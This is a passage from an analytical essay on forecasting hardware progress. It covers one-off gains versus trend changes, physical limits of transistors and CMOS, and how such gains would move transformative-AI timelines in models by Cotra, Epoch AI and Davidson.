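For a laboratory result announced in late 2026, a forecaster might reasonably subtract one or two years from the historical lag and give some probability to a much larger reduction. The larger reduction probably depends on AI systems that can do most of the experimental work. If such systems arrive only shortly before transformative AI, the hardware they help develop will come too late to change its date.

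## Telling a one-off gain from a faster trend or a higher limit

A device that reaches mass production can change a compute forecast in three ways. It can raise performance once, increase the yearly rate of improvement, or raise the limit at which improvement would have stopped. Press releases rarely distinguish between these, but the effects on the forecast are very different ten or twenty years out.

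### The three effects in numbers

If FLOP per dollar grows by 40 percent a year, a one-off threefold gain equals ln 3 ÷ ln 1.4, or 3.3 years of ordinary growth. Developers reach every later level of price-performance 3.3 years sooner, and this head start never gets longer.

If growth instead rises from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the gain after one year is only 14 percent. It overtakes the one-off gain after a little over eight years and reaches (1.6 ÷ 1.4)¹⁰, or 3.8-fold, after ten.

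A higher limit has no effect until the old one would have been reached. If the current technology can't get beyond 200 times today's level, growth of 40 percent a year will reach that limit in just under 16 years. Making the limit ten times higher would then allow almost seven more years of growth at the same rate.

| Years from now | Baseline, ceiling at 200 | One-off threefold gain | Growth of 1.6 a year | Ceiling raised to 2,000 |
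|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29 | 87 | 110 | 29 |
| 15 | 156 | 200 | 200 | 156 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 837 |

Either a one-off gain or faster growth would make hardware reach its limit sooner, in 11 to 13 years, unless the same invention also raises that limit. A forecast for 2036 therefore depends mainly on gains and growth rates, while a forecast for 2046 depends mainly on the limit.

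### What the baseline already includes

A forecast that extends the past trend already includes gains from further inventions like high-k gates and EUV lithography, so adding a separate gain for the next one counts it twice.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give some evidence for this view. They found that long-term cost trends tend to be consistent, and that past costs alone can capture them, without information about the particular events that raised or lowered each technology's costs.

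Only the unexpected part of a gain should change the forecast. If the baseline forecast already includes a 1.4-fold improvement from the next transistor generation and the actual improvement is 2-fold, the unexpected part is 2 ÷ 1.4, or 1.43-fold. That equals about one year of progress at 40 percent annual growth.

Even an invention that arrives on schedule can matter, because it makes a slowdown less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that growth stays at 1.4-fold a year for a decade and a 30 percent chance that it drops to 1.2-fold because nothing replaces the silicon channel. The average forecast is a 22-fold improvement (0.7 × 28.9 + 0.3 × 6.2). If the forecaster raises the 70 percent to 75 because of the imec transistors, the average increases by 5 percent and the median stays the same.

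### How large a surprise has to be

Progress is uneven, so a good year may be luck. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a way to check. They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

In this model, shocks are permanent. If costs drop unusually far one year, the next forecast starts from the new, lower cost and continues at the average rate. With a straight line fitted through all the years, an unusually good year counts as a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line.

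Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies by using data up to past dates to forecast what came next. They made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. On average, the random walk was more accurate than the fitted line, especially over short periods. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest chips' actual performance and use the fitted line only for the growth rate.

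The size of a typical shock, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. It was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. A shock of 0.24 multiplies or divides the cost by 1.27. If a technology normally improves 1.4-fold a year, an improvement of 1.1-fold to 1.8-fold in a given year would therefore be unremarkable.

The uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. With m years of past changes, the standard error after t years is approximately

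K × √(t + t²/m)

The t under the square root comes from shocks accumulating, and t²/m comes from uncertainty about the true average rate. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes long forecasts even less certain. The table shows how far above trend a technology must be to exceed two standard errors, with K at 0.24 and 20 years of data. Chance alone would produce a deviation this large, above or below trend, about one time in 20.

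| Years since the forecast | Surprise needed if shocks are independent | Surprise needed if good years cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 5 | 3.3-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 10 | 6.4-fold | 12-fold |

If growth rises from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the level after ten years is 3.8 times what the old trend predicted, which doesn't reach either threshold. Even with independent shocks, the change would take more than 35 years to show up clearly. Statistical proof of a modest trend change therefore comes much too late, but a change announced after only two good years is probably noise.

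This result depends heavily on K. If K were 0.10, the same change would be visible in under three years. Farmer and Lafond's data cover transistor costs, not AI accelerators, so forecasters should estimate K from their own series. They should also allow for product cycles. If a manufacturer doubles performance every second year and releases nothing in between, the yearly changes have a K of about 0.35, even though progress is regular. Comparing whole generations avoids this problem.

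A threefold jump in a single year, on top of ordinary growth, is well above the 1.6-fold threshold, which is strong evidence that something unusual happened. It is only weak evidence about the growth rate in later years, because adding that year to 20 earlier ones raises the estimated rate only from 1.40-fold to 1.48-fold a year. Using just the last few years would raise the estimate much more, but Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in detail.

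Forecasting from the number of units produced instead of from time also doesn't help much, although production of AI chips is growing quickly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is little reason to be more confident in a forecast.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

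A series of one-off gains can look like a fast trend. Nvidia has claimed that the AI performance of its chips rose about a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024, from roughly 19 trillion operations a second on a Pascal chip to 20,000 trillion on a Blackwell chip. That would be growth of 2.4-fold a year.

The Blackwell figure assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip skips calculations involving zeros. Nvidia's version requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero and doubles the rated speed. The Pascal chip lacks this feature. The Blackwell figure also uses 4-bit numbers instead of Pascal's 16-bit numbers, which raises the newer chip's rating fourfold.

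| Comparison | Gain, 2016–2024 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 1,053 | 2.4-fold |
| Without sparsity (÷ 2) | 526 | 2.2-fold |
| Also at 16 bits (÷ 4) | 132 | 1.8-fold |
| Also per piece of silicon (÷ 2) | 66 | 1.7-fold |

The last row is there because Blackwell joins two large dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. Two dies are faster than one, but they cost more to make. The remaining 1.7-fold growth is close to the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's top GPUs, and it still includes the gain from tensor cores, which were introduced in 2017.

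If developers can train a model with 4-bit numbers and get equally good results, they gain a factor of four, equal to about four years of growth at 40 percent a year. But the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. A forecaster can count the gain once, to the extent that training runs use 4-bit numbers, but should leave it out of the growth rate.

### Superconductors and other sudden jumps

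A jump can also be real and very large in one measurement but have no visible effect on computing. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record rises by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

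Ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. One was the discovery of the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ in 1987, which raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress. The rate of progress then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the following year YBa₂Cu₃O₇ did so at over 90 kelvin. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. So within two years, this one property showed a jump, a faster trend and the removal of a supposed limit.

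Computing went on as before, and even the faster rise in the record temperature for superconductivity didn't last. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 kelvin a year from 1987, it would have reached room temperature by 2023, the year of the LK-99 claim, but at ordinary pressure it was still only about 135 kelvin.

Nuclear weapons show the same difference between a physical property and its economic value. The energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

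Across the whole study, jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps exceeded a century of progress. FLOP per dollar is more like this second type, because the other components and the price can limit the effect of a gain in one component.

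The way AI Impacts measures jumps also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. At 40 percent growth a year, a ten-year jump requires a 29-fold improvement, so the threefold gain considered earlier wouldn't count. Computing may therefore have had one-off gains that matter to a forecast, even though it has had no such jumps.

A forecaster should hesitate before calling a jump a one-off, because Grace found that in many trends with a jump, the growth rate also changed around the same time. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Those 14 are about 70 percent of the 20 trends that had a jump of ten years or more. Among the 18 trends without a jump, at most one had a sharp change in growth rate.

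Some of this probably comes from the method, because when progress speeds up, the first new record can look like a jump compared with the old, slower rate. Grace calls the finding a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so neither the 70 percent nor the overall frequency applies to an ordinary trend. In a discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the AI Impacts researchers agreed that the study couldn't show how common jumps are in general. But if a forecaster sees a genuine jump in FLOP per dollar, rather than just in a material or transistor, the finding is a reason to give some weight to faster growth afterwards.

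Forecasters can sometimes see a jump coming. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1919, when they were already about four times as fast as the best ships. The equivalent in computing would be a technology that is still worse than silicon but improving faster. A forecaster who plots both trends can estimate when the new technology will overtake silicon, and should expect growth to speed up from that date.

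### The limit on shrinking transistors

Forecasts of a ceiling need a physical reason for progress to stop. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu based their forecast on transistor size. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of cores (processing units) and the process size accounted for nearly all the variation in speed. Process size is the figure in nanometres that manufacturers use to name each generation of chips.

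In the fitted equation, doubling the number of cores raises speed 1.89-fold, and halving the process size raises it 1.32-fold. Smaller transistors also make room for more cores, so the full effect of halving the process size is larger than 1.32-fold. With both effects combined, the speed of the fastest GPUs doubled every 2.7 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then added two limits. The first is that transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, where the lower figure is not much more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they reach the second limit, when the cores become too simple to work well. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. In their model, GPU speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, unless a new kind of chip replaces the current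 one.

The weakest part is the process size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that the term seems to be made up and only a stand-in for the real dimensions. In the process that manufacturers call 3-nanometre, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. The name could shrink to 0.7 nanometres without any part of the transistor reaching the size of an atom, or chips could stop getting denser while the names continue to shrink. Process size halved every 4.8 years, so moving the limit from 3 nanometres to 0.7 delays the predicted date by ten years.

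Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area, would have been a better measure, and figures for it are easy to find. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend their choice of process size by showing that it had shrunk together with the smallest dimension of the transistor, but they had few data points for FinFETs, the type of transistor in use when they wrote.

Four years later, Nvidia's specifications allow a rough check. The H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, has 336 billion, mainly on two dies that are each about the size of the H100's, or about 168 billion per die. Density therefore doubled in a little under four years, whereas the number of transistors on a GPU had doubled every 2.7 years in the older data. The total number of transistors in the package doubled in less than two years because Nvidia also used more silicon.

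The H100's rated 32-bit speed, without tensor cores, is about 67 trillion FLOP/s, and Rubin's is about 130 trillion. If speed had doubled every 2.7 years after the H100, it would have reached about 190 trillion by 2026. Speed per die has not increased. This fits the prediction of a slowdown, and Rubin's speed is already within the model's predicted range for the plateau.

But AI developers haven't experienced anything like a plateau. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model leaves out tensor cores, and Nvidia gave more of each chip to them. With tensor cores, 16-bit speed rose about 2.5-fold in the two years from the H100 to Blackwell. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu may be right about the quantity they modelled, but that quantity is no longer the most important one for AI training. It is too early to judge their dates, since the predicted window runs to 2035.

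Other forecasts of limits have had similar trouble. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, yet the price-performance of AI chips continued to improve by about 40 percent a year. It also calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory bandwidth was the constraint, and described this as a world in which GPT-5 arrives in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but the date alone doesn't disprove the calculation, because a model's name is weak evidence of its training compute. The larger problem with the calculation was that developers could spread a training run across many more chips, each with its own memory.

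In both cases the limit on one component was real, but designers improved the system in other ways. Many of those ways, such as using simpler number formats, can't keep producing gains indefinitely, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the next limit will be as easy to get around.

### The energy limit of CMOS

CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips, with two complementary types of transistor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how much computation such chips could ever do per joule. They add up the two main uses of energy:

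energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Wire capacitance, given here per metre, measures how much charge it takes to change the wire's voltage. Leakage is usually small enough to ignore.

The estimate of energy per switch starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum to hold its state reliably. The other numbers come from existing chips and estimates of how far engineers could improve them. For instance, the voltage might fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

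At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, a 4-bit operation needs about 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each. The switches use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules in total and the wires use about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues sampled the whole ranges at random and got a central estimate about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in many samples the energy for either the switches or the wires is far above its middle value.

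To compare this limit with the H100, they convert it to 16-bit operations, assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency grows by 40 percent a year from 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, the low end in 2033 and the high end in 2043. The estimate also depends on how energy use is converted between number formats. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the remaining improvement would be four times larger and the limit about four years further away.

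So far there is little evidence to test this model against, because chips are still far below the limit. At around 1,200 watts, the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's comparison does about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. That leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement before chips reach the limit.

An energy limit affects price-performance much later. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips were free, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cap computation at about 10²² operations per dollar at the CMOS efficiency limit. That is nearly 6,000 times what a dollar buys from a chip rented at $2 an hour and running at peak speed, or about 26 years of growth at 40 percent. Cotra's timelines model also caps price-performance, though she bases her cap on several sources of improvement. Before the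 2040s, the CMOS limit matters mainly to forecasters who think power, rather than money, will limit training runs.

Which breakthroughs could raise this ceiling depends on how the paper defines CMOS. The definition excludes chips that compute with light or magnetism, chips that calculate inside their memory, engineered nanomaterials, and reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. It also seems to exclude atomically thin transistors like imec's.

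A device outside the definition may not raise the maximum efficiency by much. With the middle values, a transistor that needed no energy to switch would roughly double the maximum, because the wires would use as much energy as before. Halving the voltage on the wires would raise the maximum 1.6-fold, even if the energy per switch stayed the same. A much higher maximum would require a technology that saves energy in both the transistors and the wires.

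### Signs that a change will last

Repeated gains are the most direct evidence that a breakthrough was more than a one-off. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. The ceramic superconductors set several more records within two years, though that run also ended. The thresholds from the random walk show roughly how long to wait. If FLOP per dollar doubled every year instead of growing by 40 percent, the change would stand out after about two years if shocks are independent and after about four if good years cluster.

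A breakthrough is more likely to lead to a sustained trend if the same method can deliver the next gain. Replacing silicon with a better material is a single step, whereas a manufacturer that has learned to stack layers can add more in each generation. Asterisk reported that each new release of one kind of stacked memory had 30 to 50 percent more layers than the last. Heat also limits stacking, and in 2023 it looked difficult to go beyond 12 layers in the fast memory used with AI chips.

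A funded industrial roadmap makes later steps more likely, because chipmakers and equipment suppliers have to pay for them years in advance. The roadmap should list several generations with dates and measurable targets, and companies should already be buying equipment for the first generation. A roadmap can also be a reason to expect slower progress. In the 2022 edition of the industry's own roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, the distance between gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

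The last sign is the removal of a bottleneck, which can turn a one-off gain into something like a trend change. Suppose a chip's speed grows by 40 percent a year, but the speed of a particular task is limited by memory bandwidth, which grows by 23 percent a year, doubling every 3.4 years. If a new kind of memory raises bandwidth tenfold and then improves at the old rate, the task's speed can grow by 40 percent a year for about 17 years before bandwidth limits it again.

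The imec transistors show only part of this. ASML and TSMC's involvement makes a later roadmap more plausible, but so far there has been one demonstration, with no series of dated improvements to follow. A new logic transistor also does little for memory bandwidth. For now, a forecaster can reasonably treat the imec transistors as one of the inventions already needed to sustain growth of 40 percent a year.

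## Moving the date of transformative AI

To estimate how a revised hardware forecast changes the expected date of transformative AI, a forecaster needs a model that links computing power to its arrival. The best known is biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible once a developer can afford the computation to train it, and a hardware breakthrough matters because it makes computation cheaper.

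### Cotra's biological anchors model

Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody has trained such a model, so she bases the estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a person's brain does as they grow up. The evolution anchor is all the computation done over the course of evolution, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumes that a transformative model takes about as much computation to run as a brain, with an allowance for less efficient algorithms. From this, she works out how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model would have, how many training examples it would need and how much computation each example would take. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the resulting training computation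 as about 10³² FLOP with short examples, 10³⁴ with medium ones and 10³⁷ with long ones. The genome anchor also uses long examples, but bases the number of parameters on the human genome.

Cotra then weights the anchors and combines them into one extremely wide probability distribution. AI forecaster Matthew Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that the distribution gives meaningful probability to requirements from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

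The rest of the model estimates when someone could afford that much compute. It multiplies FLOP per dollar by what a developer would spend on one training run, and reduces the requirement over time as algorithms improve. The inputs below come from Cotra's 2020 model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains the reasoning behind most of them.

| Input | Value in 2025 | Rate of change | Limit |
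|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| Training requirement | Depends on the anchor | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 10- to 100,000-fold reduction |

In 2040, for example, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2⁶, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹, FLOP. Cotra expects a project could spend $100 billion on training computation by then, which pays for 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms have halved the requirement every three years since 2020, this is equivalent to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is enough if the 2020 requirement is 10³² FLOP, but almost 40 times too little if it is 10³⁴.

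The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution of required computation that lies below the computation available that year. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, this probability reaches about 46 percent by 2050. In 2022, she moved her overall median date from 2050 to 2040.

### Where the long-run hardware rate comes from

The model's growth assumption is ambitious because of how long the growth lasts. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32 percent a year, which is slower than the 40 percent baseline for AI chips. But the growth continues for about 50 years, taking FLOP per dollar from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴, a 2.5-million-fold improvement.

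The foreseeable improvements Cotra lists, from better transistors to cheaper manufacturing, together give only about a 144-fold gain. The remaining factor of roughly 17,000 has to come from something else. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra says there is a substantial possibility of unforeseen improvements to silicon or a move to "an exotic form of hardware". She mentions optical computing in particular, and regards three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as more distant.

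Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that electricity costs would limit ordinary CMOS chips to about 10²² FLOP per dollar. Cotra's projection passes that limit around 2061, and its ceiling is 100 times higher. Reaching that ceiling would require much cheaper electricity or a technology other than CMOS.

Cotra's forecast therefore already partly includes an optical breakthrough. In September 2024, Parmigiani and Chu of Microsoft estimated that their optical computer could, at scale, do about 450 trillion operations a second per watt, 100 times as many as leading GPUs. The current machine is still small and, according to IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI*, handles only limited tasks. If Microsoft achieved the projected efficiency, a forecaster using Cotra's rate shouldn't add a further hundredfold gain, since her rate already assumes a breakthrough of this kind.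 Forecasters with a slower long-run rate, such as the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, would need to update more. Hadshar thinks the long-run difference comes mostly from how likely people consider such technologies.

Cotra said the hardware forecasts were the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and that she had not read the chip industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts. She thought her forecast was most solid until about 2040, and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that.

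### Barnett's objections

Barnett thought Cotra's forecast assumed hardware would improve too quickly. Price-performance had doubled only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he expected it to keep doubling every three to four years or to slow further as chips approached physical limits. He gave a 20 percent chance that progress would speed up over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30, which left about an 80 percent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

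Over 25 years, a doubling time of 2.5 years gives a 1,024-fold improvement, while one of 3.5 years gives a 141-fold improvement. Cotra knew about the slower trend but chose a faster rate, partly because the older, faster growth had lasted much longer and had continued through changes from one kind of hardware to another. She also noted that Nvidia's A100 was a big improvement on the chip it replaced. Barnett considered both reasons weak, especially the second.

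Barnett was right to distrust an argument from a single chip. But the trends fitted to AI accelerators, with doubling times of about two years, are faster than either his rate or Cotra's. One reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had suggested that this could happen because AI chips can gain from specialisation, better networking and simpler number formats even if computing in general doesn't. The same reader doubted that specialisation could keep the trend faster permanently, so Barnett may still be right about the later decades.

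A commenter from the chip industry argued that the cost of factories limits hardware progress. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the entire world's output by around 2080, so hardware progress that depends on ever more expensive factories must slow well before then. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

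Barnett also objected that Cotra used a single number for the hardware rate, and likewise for algorithms and spending. The final distribution therefore reflects only her uncertainty about the training requirement, and Barnett expected it to become much wider once she included her uncertainty about the other inputs.

The effect on the width of the distribution is probably smaller than he thought, at least for the next few decades. If the doubling time is between 2 and 3.5 years, FLOP per dollar after 25 years will be between 141 and 5,800 times today's level, a range of 1.6 powers of ten. Half that range, 0.8, can serve as the standard deviation. If the training requirement has a standard deviation of 4 powers of ten, a rough guess from its range, and the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 0.8²), or 4.08. Changing the rate itself matters more because it moves the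 whole distribution in one direction, while extra uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

### The same input in two later models

Epoch AI built a model that avoids the single-number problem by running many simulations with inputs drawn at random from a range. It uses the Direct Approach, a method that Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, to estimate the training requirement from measurements of how language models improve with more computation. The requirement is the amount of training a model would need before a judge had to read something about as long as a scientific paper to tell its writing from a human expert's.

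In the model, FLOP per dollar starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023. It then follows Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's projection of GPU speed, which levels off when transistors stop shrinking, multiplied by a gain of up to 250-fold from specialised chip designs. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084.

The Direct Approach model also assumes that developers keep chips longer when hardware improves slowly. It sets the useful life of a GPU at 1.2 ÷ (yearly growth in speed + 0.1) years. At 30 percent growth a chip lasts three years, and with no growth it lasts 12, so if hardware progress stopped, the longer life alone would quadruple the computation developers get from each dollar of hardware.

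In this formula, a sudden breakthrough has the strange effect of lowering FLOP per dollar at first. If speed normally grows 40 percent a year and a new device triples it on top of that, chips bought that year last only about four months, so the model's FLOP per dollar would fall to less than half its trend value before recovering. A forecaster testing a breakthrough in this model should spread the gain over several years.

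In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, chips improve in response to spending on hardware research rather than at a fixed rate, and AI systems gradually take over some of that research. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He estimates that AI able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AGI. By that stage, he expects AI to speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8.

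In Davidson's model, a hardware gain can bring forward the date when AI starts to speed up research, along with all later developments. A gain that arrives during the acceleration saves less time, because effective compute is already growing at least fivefold a year, and possibly 100-fold.

### From a hardware gain to a number of years

For a one-off gain, a forecaster can do without a full model. Suppose effective compute is C today and grows by a factor of g each year, and transformative AI requires R. The number of years until it arrives is

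t = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln g

A hardware gain of G multiplies C by G and leaves everything else the same. Subtracting the new time from the old one gives

years sooner = ln G ÷ ln g

The requirement R cancels out, so two forecasters who disagree about it by a factor of a million should move their dates by the same amount, provided they agree about g and the hardware arrives before either date.

A hardware breakthrough moves the date less when effective compute is already growing quickly. For a threefold gain, ln G is 1.10. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, one estimate of its recent pace, the date moves by about five and a half months. At 3.6-fold, the recent growth in training compute alone, it moves by 10 months. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, and only hardware price-performance grew, at 1.4-fold a year, the date would move by 3.3 years.

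In 2022, Cotra raised her 2025 figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a factor of 9.5. The newer A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the chip she had used, big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about half. In her model, hardware and spending both double every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every three, so effective compute grows about 2.2-fold a year and the correction equals 2.9 years of growth. It equals 4.2 years once spending has reached its limit and grows only as fast as GDP. Her median date for transformative AI moved by ten years, so more than half of that must have come from other changes.

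A lasting change in the growth rate needs a different formula because its effect builds up over time. If transformative AI is T years away when compute grows g-fold a year, faster growth of h-fold a year brings it to T × ln g ÷ ln h years away. Raising hardware growth from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year raises growth in training compute from 3.6-fold to 4.1-fold and shortens a ten-year wait by about 11 months. If only hardware improves, the same change shortens a 25-year wait by seven years.

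Forecasters still have to multiply the shift by the probability that the result is real and reaches production in time. For the imec transistors, the earlier estimate was 19.6 percent by 2035. If a device with that probability offered a threefold gain for whole systems, the expected shift would be about one month at growth of 10.7 times a year, two months at 3.6 times and eight months at 1.4 times. The median date moves by roughly the same amount as the average, as long as the forecast is spread over many years.

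Because the device has a 19.6 percent chance of success, it would have to bring transformative AI forward by 5.1 years if it succeeded to justify moving the forecast a full year earlier. That would take a 5.6-fold gain for the whole system if growth is 1.4-fold a year, or nearly 700-fold if growth is 3.6-fold a year. A forecaster who expected transformative AI in 2035 before the imec announcement therefore has no good reason to change the date to 2034.

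Developers also don't replace all their chips at once. For example, they might replace a quarter of their computing capacity each year with chips three times as good as the ones they would otherwise have bought.

| Years after introduction | Share replaced | Overall gain | Shift at growth of 10.7 | Shift at 3.6 | Shift at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.5-fold | 2 months | 4 months | 1.2 years |
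| 2 | 50% | 2-fold | 4 months | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5-fold | 5 months | 9 months | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 100% | 3-fold | 6 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |

The relevant row is the one for the year transformative AI would arrive. If that is a year after the chips go on sale, less than half of the full shift applies. Replacement would be faster than this while total computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, because chips less than a year old would make up 70 percent of the total. But a new kind of chip may take several years to reach full production, which would slow replacement.

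### Whether the hardware arrives in time

New hardware can bring forward transformative AI only if it is deployed before transformative AI would otherwise arrive. A device that enters data centres in 2040 doesn't change the probability that transformative AI arrives before then, so a forecast with a median of 2030 keeps the same median.

The average date can still move a little. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gives a 43 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after 2030 and a 15 percent chance that it arrives after 2050, so the chance that it arrives after 2040 is perhaps 20 percent. If a threefold gain brought all of the post-2040 dates forward by 3.3 years, the average would move about eight months earlier.

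The table shows how far a threefold gain moves the median, assuming the device is certain to work and developers adopt it immediately. Each row uses a growth rate that might accompany its median, because slower growth tends to mean a later date.

| Median before the news | Growth in effective compute | Hardware arrives in 2028 | In 2035 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10.7-fold a year | 6 months sooner | No change | No change |
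| 2040 | 3.6-fold a year | 10 months sooner | 10 months sooner | No change |
| 2050 | 1.4-fold a year | 3.3 years sooner | 3.3 years sooner | 3.3 years sooner |

With Gargini's 15-year lag, a device that a laboratory demonstrates in 2026 reaches mass production in 2041. Someone who expects transformative AI around 2030 can therefore ignore nearly all laboratory results and concentrate on chips that manufacturers have already announced, while someone who expects it around 2050 has a reason to follow the laboratory work too.

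Current forecasts fall on both sides of this divide, but they aren't all about the same event. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the five to six months from a threefold hardware gain would amount to little more than one doubling. An important milestone in the group's forecasts is AI that can take over the coding work at an AI company, expected around the end of this decade, and hardware arriving in 2040 would be too late to affect it.

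The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so hardware that arrives in 2040 could still affect when such AI is developed.

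Neither milestone is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, and AI that can write a company's code could arrive years before AI that can do every office job. So a forecaster shouldn't average the two forecasts or treat the gap between them as disagreement. It's better to choose one milestone and compare its date with the year the hardware is likely to arrive.

### How much weight hardware deserves

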